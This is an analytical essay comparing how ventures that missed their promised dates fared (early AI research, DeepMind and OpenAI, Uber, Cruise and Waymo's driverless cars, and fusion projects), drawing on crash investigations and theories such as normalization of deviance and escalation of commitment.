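This evidence favoured neural networks, but it was not strong enough to predict their success in 2012. XCON had also performed well on a narrow commercial task, and expert systems had collapsed anyway. Critics had a reasonable theory that large networks would get stuck on poor solutions during training, and only experiments with bigger networks showed that this rarely mattered. The choice was harder than it looks now that Hinton has turned out to be right and people remember his stubbornness as foresight. Genetic algorithms, which evolve programs by mixing and selecting them, also had devoted supporters in the 1990s.

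### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

By 2010 companies were using machine learning routinely, but researchers could still damage their reputations by talking about human-level AI. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London that year with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, later recalled an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences. The founders raised money from wealthy individuals who already took AGI seriously, including the investor Peter Thiel. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

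OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had won the ImageNet contest with Hinton. Deep learning was already booming by then, although Altman has said people thought the founders were insane to announce that they would work on AGI. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donations eventually came to about $130 million. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016.

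The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI risked ridicule when they chose AGI, so they were not simply following fashion, and this is some evidence that they meant it. But they did not risk much income. Hinton and Bengio had worked through years when papers on their subject were hard to publish and grants were small. Nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI has had to choose between the goal and a salary in that way, and most of their current staff joined after work on AGI had become respectable and very well paid.

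Vicarious, a less famous company founded in California in 2010, also set out to build human-level AI and, like DeepMind, had Thiel and Musk among its backers. Its founders accepted the same stigma as DeepMind's in the same year, but the company still turned from that goal to software for industrial robots. A robotics company owned by Google's parent bought it in 2022.

The two AI winters don't show what happens to safety work when money runs out, because the field had almost none to cut. The mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 that people would need to keep a superintelligent machine under control, but the laboratories and expert-system companies of the next three decades had no teams working on the problem. In 2011 Legg called AI the biggest risk of the century, and OpenAI's founders later gave safety as one of their reasons for starting it. AI companies now employ safety researchers,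 whom they could lay off in a new winter.

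## Driverless car companies and safety under delay

Driverless car companies resemble AGI companies more closely than fusion companies do. Their product was AI, investors expected it to transform transport, and companies that fell behind schedule had to catch up on public roads, where their mistakes could kill people.

### The promised dates

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google (later Waymo) | 2012: driverless cars for ordinary people within five years | Opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
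| Tesla | 2015: complete autonomy in about two years; 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Ford, with Argo AI | 2016: ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Closed Argo AI in October 2022 |
| General Motors, with Cruise | 2017: robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Opened driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
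| Uber | A driverless service by the end of 2018 | Test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018; Uber sold the unit in 2020 |

Between Elon Musk's 2015 and 2019 forecasts, Tesla's predicted date for self-driving cars moved back about three years in a little over three years, a slip rate of roughly 0.9. Tesla had less reason than most companies to forecast cautiously, because optimistic forecasts helped it sell an option called Full Self-Driving from 2016, years before the cars could drive themselves. In 2024 Tesla redefined the product's goal by adding "Supervised" to the name, although Musk kept promising robotaxis.

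Argo AI had two rich backers, Ford and Volkswagen, and no crash comparable to Uber's or Cruise's. Ford decided that profitable driverless cars were still far away, wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its effort to systems that assist a human driver. Like Lockheed Martin with fusion, Ford had a large business that did not depend on the project, so it could easily stop.

### Uber's crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The one employee on board, the operator, was supposed to take over if the system made a mistake.

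The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published the car's record of the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it predicted or did |
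|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back braking for one second |
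| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

The system predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

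Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the delay, it braked firmly only if that could prevent the crash altogether. If a crash was unavoidable within the system's braking limit, it slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

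When the system recognized the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour and was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from that speed in about 68 feet. Without the delay, and assuming the brakes took a fifth of a second to act, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 14 miles an hour instead of 39.

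The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled during tests because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, later re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. After the original crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so both systems could run at the same time.

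That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put a second employee in each car to record the system's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to one person, which removed someone who might have noticed the danger or told the driver to put her phone away.

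The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had no effective plan for this. Supervisors rarely checked Uber's video of its operators, but they had still caught 18 breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB also blamed Arizona for not reviewing companies' safety plans before letting them test, and Herzberg for crossing there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

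### Was Uber's schedule to blame?

Uber was well behind its competitors. Its cars needed human intervention about every 13 miles, compared with 5,600 miles for Waymo's, according to documents obtained by the New York Times and summarized by Boing Boing (2018). At that rate, an operator on the 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe would have to step in almost once a lap. Differences between the roads the companies drove on can hardly explain a gap of more than 400 to one.

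The unit's managers also had reason to fear that Uber would close it. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered doing so because it would cost billions, according to Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*. He was due to visit and take a ride in April 2018. Autofile (2018), also drawing on the New York Times, describes mounting pressure to impress executives and open a service by the end of the year.

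This shows that the pressure existed, but the evidence that it affected particular decisions varies. The evidence is strongest for Uber's decision to use one operator per car instead of two. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's job simple enough for the driver to do. Some employees had objected on safety grounds (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). Uber did give up a safeguard so that it could test faster, although running more cars is not the same as meeting a deadline.

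The evidence about braking is weaker. Seven current and former employees told Business Insider, for an investigation published in November 2018, that managers wanted a smooth ride for Khosrowshahi and that a planning document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days after that document went out, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. But the reason they gave was that sudden braking or swerving could cause a crash if other drivers were not paying attention. The timing is suspicious, but the engineers may have meant what they wrote.

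Their reasoning depended on an alert operator, and Uber had just made it harder for operators to stay alert. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a blog post responding to the investigation, argues that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes, so the main fault was how Uber chose and supervised its operators. If so, Uber's most damaging decision was also the one most clearly linked to its hurry.

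No comparable evidence links the schedule to the disabled Volvo brakes, for which Uber gave a technical reason, or to the supervisors' failure to watch the videos. The NTSB's findings do not mention schedule pressure. Business Insider's sources were anonymous, and some blamed poor communication between teams more than any wish to deceive the new chief executive. Several also said bonuses rewarded staff for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people received such bonuses and that it had since ended them.

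Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed its leaders to warn that safety drivers were poorly trained and to ask for a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also wrote that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*. The email came too soon before the crash to show that managers would have ignored it. They had more time to act on the earlier objections and the 18 phone violations, and their response to those fits the theory that organizations come to accept warning signs as normal.

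Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop, with two people in each car and a limit of 25 miles an hour. According to Business Insider, Khosrowshahi told staff at a meeting, "we have screwed up". Yet in September 2018, while the cars were still off the road, the unit's leaders were told that they needed to demonstrate something "very publicly by 2019". Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another driverless vehicle company, in 2020. By April 2025, Uber was offering rides in Waymo's cars through its app (Jones, 2025, *Uber CEO*).

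### Cruise

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. After missing its 2019 deadline, Cruise expanded quickly, and GM told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from it in 2025. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her too. According to Cruise, the car could not have avoided her. The car stopped, but its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

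Cruise's handling of the regulators damaged its business more than the software error did. At meetings with officials, staff played or tried to play a video showing the dragging, but connection problems sometimes stopped officials from seeing it. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. They also kept giving journalists incomplete information after they knew more.

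Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company soon stopped its driverless service everywhere. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at the company had intended to deceive regulators, according to CBT News. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise paid for the review, which is a reason for caution, but Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially believed it had shown regulators the full video, which makes the finding about intent more plausible.

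In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The written report had left out the dragging. Cruise also paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, after first offering the latter $75,000. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that GM spent on Cruise. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm, because it could not run its driverless service in San Francisco without them.

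Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other leaders left or lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its workforce. Cruise returned to the road with human drivers in 2024, but that December GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It moved the technical work to driver assistance for its own cars, much as Ford had done.

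Schedule pressure is harder to find at Cruise than at Uber. The revenue target and the new permission to expand gave managers a motive to play down the crash, but we can't conclude that they acted for that reason. Quinn Emanuel did not include a deadline among the reasons it gave for the failure. There is also no good evidence that haste caused the software's mistake about the side impact.

### Waymo

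In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Around 2013 it tested a system that drove on motorways while a person supervised. Waymo's then chief executive, John Krafcik, said in 2017 that the company had abandoned the system after cameras showed employees napping and using their phones. Google had seen the danger of inattentive operators years before Uber's crash, and gave up a product it might have sold early.

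Waymo still made promises it could not keep. Nine days after Herzberg's death, it announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in two years, enough for a million trips a day. In November 2026 its whole fleet had 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo continued slowly after the dates slipped. It did not report its first million miles without anyone at the wheel until February 2023, when it published a summary of its crash record (Waymo, 2023). Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for everything until 2020, when outside investors joined it in a funding round that began at $2.25 billion. In October 2024, two months before GM gave up on Cruise, Waymo raised another $5.6 billion, mostly from Alphabet and existing investors.

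Waymo then grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*). In September 2026 it completed about 357,000 a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half of their miles in the state without a passenger, so the service may still be expensive to run.

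Waymo publishes its crash data, which lets outsiders check its claims. Through June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. For crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo reports a 95% reduction.

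An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. In Los Angeles, crashes tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell, according to Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026).

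The data are less informative about deaths. The American death rate is a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo's cars also keep to roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Some of Waymo's recent fixes have also failed. In May 2026 its cars drove into construction zones on California freeways, and the company accepted restrictions and made changes. After returning to the freeways, its cars were involved in 11 more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody was hurt. In the same week as the last incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic.

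California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED reports in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. This was its second halt in California in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo recalled its entire fleet over the problem, and its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. It issued another recall the same day because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled them to.

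Waymo's cars have also passed school buses that were letting children on or off. The company finished a software update in November 2025 to stop this. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Federal investigators are separately examining a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries.

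No evidence so far connects these failures to a deadline, but Waymo expanded its service before it had fully solved either problem. Although its average safety record is good, a construction worker in a closed lane could still be at risk.

### Wealth, leadership or regulation

Alphabet's wealth probably helped Waymo to wait. Uber was losing money heavily while its self-driving unit spent $600 million a year or more, so the unit had to justify itself quickly. Wealth explains safety less well. GM spent over $10 billion on Cruise, which was not short of money when its staff failed to mention the dragging. Rich parent companies can also give up, as GM and Ford both did.

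Leadership explains the details better. Google abandoned a product because its testers stopped paying attention, while Uber's managers removed the second operator over their staff's objections. At Cruise, the outside review blamed leadership directly, and GM accepted this, according to *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). But this explanation is vulnerable to hindsight, because investigators went through Uber's and Cruise's internal records after something had gone badly wrong, and nobody has searched Waymo's in the same way. Money and leadership are also hard to separate, since managers can be patient more easily when they do not expect the company to close their unit.

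Regulation cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo tested in Arizona under the same loose rules as Uber and operated in San Francisco under the same agencies as Cruise. But regulators affected what happened after the failures. California took Cruise's cars off the road within weeks and Waymo's off the freeways within days, whereas Arizona suspended Uber only after someone had died. Stricter rules in Arizona might have forced Uber to explain how one operator could safely do two jobs.

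Three companies are too few to separate these explanations, especially since each had different funding, managers and local rules. Chance also played a part. If the hit-and-run driver in San Francisco had thrown the woman into another lane, Cruise might have kept its permits and GM might still be paying for robotaxis. But missing a deadline is not enough to make a company unsafe, since Waymo missed its dates by years and still built up a better safety record than human drivers.

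## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets the ventures side by side. A dash under slip rate means that there are no two dates to compare.

| Case | Source of money | Second mission | Slip rate | Change of goal | Safety evidence | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US magnetic fusion | Annual federal budgets | Plasma science | 0.82–0.93 | Science replaced the power plant in the 1990s | Little | Survived large cuts, now turning back to energy |
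| ITER | Seven members under a treaty | Contracts at home, prestige | 1.0 (first milestone), 0.5 (deuterium–tritium) | Q of 10 replaced ignition | Regulator refused assembly and criticized safety culture | Under construction |
| NIF | Weapons budget | Maintaining nuclear weapons | 1.4 (1995–2000) | Finding out whether ignition was possible replaced achieving it | Slow reporting of bad news about costs | Ignited ten years late |
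| KMS Fusion | Investors, then federal contracts | Making fuel targets | – | Supplying targets replaced building reactors | None | Closed in 1993 |
| TAE | Investors | Power electronics, cancer treatment | – | Broader mission | Little | Awaiting a merger |
| General Fusion | Investors, then the stock market | None | – | Smaller machine replaced the demonstration plant | Little | Aiming for milestones in 2028 |
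| Commonwealth | Investors | None | 0.5 | None | Little | Building its test machine |
| Helion | Investors | Possibly power electronics | Up to 0.3 (full power) | Dropped the word "net" | Licences for an unbuilt plant | Building its plant |
| Lockheed Martin | Rich parent | None | – | None | None | Ended |
| Strategic Computing | Defence budget | Military computing | – | Faster computers replaced AI | None | Gave up its AI goals |
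| Neural networks | University salaries, small grants | Teaching | – | None in Hinton's group | None | Succeeded in 2012 |
| Cyc | Company consortium, then contracts | Contract work | Up to 2 | Lenat declared it essentially done | None | Company survives, goal unmet |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Loss-making parent | None | – | None | Fatal crash, inadequate safety culture | Sold in 2020 |
| Cruise | Rich parent | None | – | Driver assistance replaced robotaxis | Crash, false report to investigators | Lost its funding in 2024 |
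| Argo AI | Two rich backers | None | – | Driver assistance replaced driverless cars | No comparable crash | Closed in 2022 |
| Waymo | Rich parent, later other investors too | None | – | None | Fewer crashes than human drivers, but a freeway ban | Carrying passengers |

The slip rate is a poor guide to which ventures kept going. Cyc has one of the worst rates in the table but continued after its founder died, while Lockheed Martin gave up after missing a single date. The rates also cover very different periods, so a company with four years of forecasts may look better than a programme with forty-five. Survivorship bias affects the whole table, since a venture that closed quietly after two years left little to record.

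### Whose money outlasted a missed date

Funding committed by treaty has been the hardest to withdraw, because under ITER's exit terms a member gains little by leaving when the project misses a deadline. Members seem to have found it easier to stay and pay less.

A second mission, such as defence, protects a project only while its sponsor thinks the project is a good way to serve that mission. Defence money lasted at NIF because weapons scientists needed the facility once they could no longer test bombs. The early AI laboratories lost funding when Congress told ARPA to fund only work with a direct military use. Strategic Computing was a military programme from the start, but its managers still moved the money from AI to faster computers.

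Annual budgets were the most exposed to events unrelated to progress. Funding for magnetic fusion rose when oil became scarce and fell when it became cheap. TFTR set its power record in 1994, and the US Congress elected that year cut the programme and closed the machine.

Investors have been surprisingly forgiving. Commonwealth, Helion and General Fusion all raised money after missing dates, Helion at a much higher valuation. But they raised it during a boom in fusion investment, so nobody knows how patient the same investors would be in a slump. When KMS had to look for a second backer in the 1970s, it found only the government.

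Wealthy parent companies included both the most patient sponsors and the quickest to leave. Alphabet funded Waymo through years of missed dates, while Ford, GM and Lockheed Martin stopped funding their projects when they still had plenty of money. Ford and GM gave reasons related to the work, unlike Congress when it cut fusion funding in the 1990s.

How hard it was to leave explains much of the difference between sponsors. It doesn't explain why Alphabet stayed with Waymo, because Alphabet could have left about as easily as Ford left Argo. But Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver by 2020, and Argo never got that far, so progress probably did matter to sponsors who were free to leave.

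### What happened to the promises

A project that misses its date can announce a later one, which lets outsiders measure the delay. ITER did this repeatedly, and Commonwealth did it with SPARC. Publicly funded projects often had to give a new date because a council, a parliament or an auditor asked for the schedule.

Ventures weakened their milestones under almost every kind of funding. ITER's members gave up ignition to halve the cost, the Energy Department lowered its goal for NIF, and Helion stopped promising "net" electricity from Polaris. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving option. ITER's members and the Energy Department made their changes more openly, in official plans, while Helion reworded its website.

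Some projects stopped giving a date. In the 1990s Congress ordered the American magnetic fusion programme to do so, and Helion chose to when it gave no year for Polaris's electricity target. Most of the dashes in the table are for companies, which often gave no second date precise enough to compare with the first.

It is harder to spot when a venture publishes less. Helion and Cycorp, which depended on private money or contracts, published little, but Commonwealth also depends on investors and has been much more open. Publicly funded projects are not always open either. ITER left the shortfall that staff unions described two months later out of its announcement of the June 2026 Council meeting. Companies seem more inclined to disclose less, though part of that impression may come from auditors publishing the failings of public projects and rarely examining private ones.

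Donovan (2025), who describes himself as a longtime proponent of fusion, argues in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that easy promises deprive the hardest engineering of money and skilled people. KMS fits his complaint because it drew attention with neutrons from targets that could never have led to a reactor. Commonwealth also promised early results, but it doesn't fit the complaint because it spent investors' money on one of the hard problems, a new kind of magnet.

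### Safety failures and silence

Investigators or regulators documented serious safety failures at Uber, Cruise and ITER. NIF's auditors found that managers had been slow to report bad news, though about costs rather than safety. Most of the other rows have little or nothing in the safety column, which could mean that people were careful, that the work was harmless or that nobody looked. Writing rules for Cyc was unlikely to injure anyone, and the private fusion companies have so far run only test machines.

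Counting failures would therefore be a bad way to compare these organizations. ITER's misshapen vessel sectors are on record largely because French inspectors examined them and the regulator published its objections. A company building ITER in a country with no such regulator might have a cleaner record despite building a worse reactor.

The cases differ clearly in when an outsider could step in. The French regulator could refuse permission before ITER assembled the vacuum vessel, while the machine was still empty and harmless. California let Cruise and Waymo carry passengers, then restricted them after things had gone wrong. Arizona did not review Uber's safety plan before allowing it to test, and suspended testing only after Elaine Herzberg's death. The Energy Department supervised NIF but also wanted it to succeed. Early review has drawbacks, including rules that may not suit a new machine,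 as ITER's exemption from the pressure rules showed. But it leaves less to the judgment of managers who are already behind schedule.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how that judgment can go wrong by examining the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber seals in its booster rockets were a known problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule, but the archives showed that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. Engineers kept fixing the seals, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against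 flying below 53°F. They didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People accept one departure from the standard, nothing terrible happens, and the next departure looks smaller because they compare it with the last one. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers had come to share a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". Her explanation included both schedule pressure and the way knowledge stayed inside separate parts of the organization.

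A second shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank hit a wing, and the official report found the same pattern. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the report's chapter on the history behind the accident. Hindsight is also a problem, since every large project tolerates small faults and investigators study the faults that came before a disaster.

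Uber fits the theory in one respect, because it kept relying on lone operators after its supervisors had repeatedly caught people breaking the phone rules. Its removal of the second operator fits less well, because that was a single decision and some employees objected at the time. Cruise hardly fits, because there is no known series of earlier draggings that its staff had learned to tolerate, and its most damaging failure was leaving out information when it spoke to officials afterwards. ITER's hold point is a partial remedy for the drift Vaughan described, because the regulator compares each request with the safety case rather than with what ITER was previously allowed to do.

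### When it makes sense to continue

Persistence after a missed date is not necessarily a mistake. A sponsor should continue if

chance of success × value of success > remaining cost.

Past spending isn't in the formula because stopping won't recover it. The value of any second mission belongs on the left-hand side, so NIF's sponsor could sensibly keep the laser running even when it doubted ignition was possible.

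The difficult part is the chance of success, which should fall with each failure. Suppose a sponsor thinks a method has a 50% chance of working at all. If it can work, each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding, and if it can't, every attempt will fail. Each attempt costs $1 billion, and success is worth $10 billion.

In a hypothetical group of 100 such projects, the method is workable in 50, and 20 of those succeed at the first attempt. Of the 80 that fail, 30 have a workable method, so one failure lowers the chance that a project's method is workable from 50% to 37.5%. At the second attempt, 12 of the 30 succeed, which leaves 18 workable projects among 68 failures, or 26%.

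| Failed attempts so far | Chance the method is workable | Chance the next attempt succeeds | Expected value of the next attempt | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | $2.0 billion | Yes |
| 1 | 37.5% | 15% | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| 2 | 26% | 10.6% | $1.06 billion | Barely |
| 3 | 18% | 7.1% | $0.71 billion | No |

The sponsor should stop after the third failure, because a fourth attempt would return only 71 cents on the dollar on average, and any later attempt would return less. By then it will have spent $3 billion, and it will be tempted to spend a fourth billion so that the first three are not wasted.

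The more success is worth, the more attempts are justified, but the number of attempts rises much more slowly than the value because each failure greatly reduces the chance that the method works. If success were worth $100 billion, the sponsor should stop after eight failures, and at $1 trillion it should stop after twelve. Raising the value a hundredfold, from $10 billion to $1 trillion, only quadruples the number of attempts.

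That result depends on the 40%. A sponsor who thought a workable method had only a 5% chance per attempt would learn very little from a failure, and its estimate would fall from 50% to just under 49%. Failure should make people who expected success soon much less confident, but those who always said it would take fifty tries can reasonably carry on, and it's very hard to prove them wrong. This is a good reason to write down the expected number of attempts before starting.

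A delay is also evidence to a sponsor about the method only if somebody actually tried it. NIF's failure in 2012 was therefore much more informative than the absence in 1998 of a fusion reactor that Congress had never paid for.

Even then, the example leaves out learning. It gives every attempt the same odds, whereas NIF's researchers found out why their capsules were failing and improved them. A sponsor deciding whether to pay again should ask what will be different next time. If little will change, the table applies. A sponsor who stops at the right moment will still sometimes give up on a project that would have worked, since at that point in the example the method has an 18% chance of being workable.

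### Why sponsors might go on too long

The psychologist Barry Staw thought that people break this rule when the bad decision was their own. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), he asked participants to imagine running a company's finances. Some chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10 million for development, and others read that somebody else had chosen. Each participant then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the lines. People put far more into a failing line if they had picked it themselves. Staw called this escalation of commitment, and one explanation is that they were trying to justify their first choice.

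Later experiments have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave Staw's scenario to Polish speakers and found no escalation among the 365 whose answers they kept. Participants gave more to whichever line was doing better. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw's participants briefly justified their first decision, and that step may have been what made people feel responsible. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), which used the methods of experimental economics, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. The effect is probably real under some conditions, but it's too unreliable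 to assume in any particular manager.

Sam Altman was already Helion's chairman when he made his large investment, after the company first missed a target. This is consistent with escalation of commitment but doesn't confirm it, because he may have had good reasons to believe in the machine. Keith Brueckner is a clear exception, since he left KMS once he came to doubt the theory behind its work.

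Staw's result also implies that people who inherit a project should find it easier to stop than those who started it. The Reagan administration and the Congress elected in 1994 both inherited the fusion programme and cut it. But Bill Richardson, who inherited NIF, funded its overrun.

Meyer and Zucker, in their 1989 book *Permanently Failing Organizations*, put less weight on any one person's mistake. They separated an organization's performance from its persistence, and argued that persistence depends on the competing interests of owners, managers, workers and the public. In Marion and Bacon's account of the argument, in *Organizational Extinction and Complex Systems*, owners mostly want profits, while workers and customers want the organization to continue. If it performs badly, those who want it to continue may be strong enough to keep it open, as when a union blocks the closure of an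 unproductive factory. A failing organization can therefore miss its goals for decades and stay open.

ITER fits well because its contractors, its staff and the governments that fought to host it all have reasons to keep it going whether or not it meets its deadlines. Cycorp fits for a different reason. Marion and Bacon quote research by Gimeno and colleagues which found that a small firm's survival depends partly on how satisfying the founder finds the work and what other jobs are available. Lenat could keep Cycorp, which was employee-owned, open as long as its contracts paid the wages.

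Argo AI is the counter-example, because its staff presumably wanted to keep their jobs but could not make Ford fund the company. The theory's main weakness is that its defenders can explain this case by saying Ford had more power. Unless somebody measures each group's power beforehand, the group that got its way will always look like the strongest. Marion and Bacon object that an organization's fate depends on its wider network of suppliers, customers and related bodies. Their evidence is thin because they compared only two declining non-profits with one healthy one, though ITER's 900 European contractors and research partners are the sort of network they have in mind.

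The word "permanent" is also hard to apply. Marion and Bacon count a serious lowering of goals as failure, so by their standard NIF was failing in 2016, yet it achieved ignition six years later.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies seldom closed when they lost money, because managers expected their sponsor, the government, to rescue them. He called this a soft budget constraint. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to cover its costs from what it earns or was promised, and closes if it can't.

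Kornai stressed the state's paternal attitude to its firms. Maskin and Xu, in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, survey later work that treats the rescue as a commitment problem, in which the sponsor would like to threaten to stop but can't make the threat believable. Suppose a project costs $100 million, goes badly, and needs another $100 million to produce something worth $150 million. Nobody would have agreed at the start to pay $200 million for that. Once the first $100 million is spent, though, a sponsor following the rule for continuing will pay the second. It can therefore follow the rule at every step and still end up with a project it should never have started. Managers who expect the second payment have a reason to begin with a low estimate.

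NIF's overrun looks much like this, because the Energy Department covered it even after Congress had threatened to terminate the project. But nobody has shown that Livermore set its first estimate low on purpose.

The magnetic mirror at Livermore is an exception. The same department closed it unused after Livermore had finished building it. A rescue should have been most tempting then, because only the cost of running the experiments remained. A government that can always find more money may be unable to make a believable threat to stop funding a project, but the fusion office had a fixed budget from Congress.

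Private money doesn't divide neatly into hard and soft either. The milestones that Helion's investors set in 2021 were about as hard as a budget constraint gets, but the company got around them by selling new shares. Maskin and Xu's version of the theory explains why an old sponsor, which already has money in the project, pays a second time, but not why a new investor with no earlier investment to rescue would join.

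## How AGI companies would fare in a downturn

AI models are still improving quickly in December 2026, whereas stalled progress stopped Cyc and delayed NIF. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

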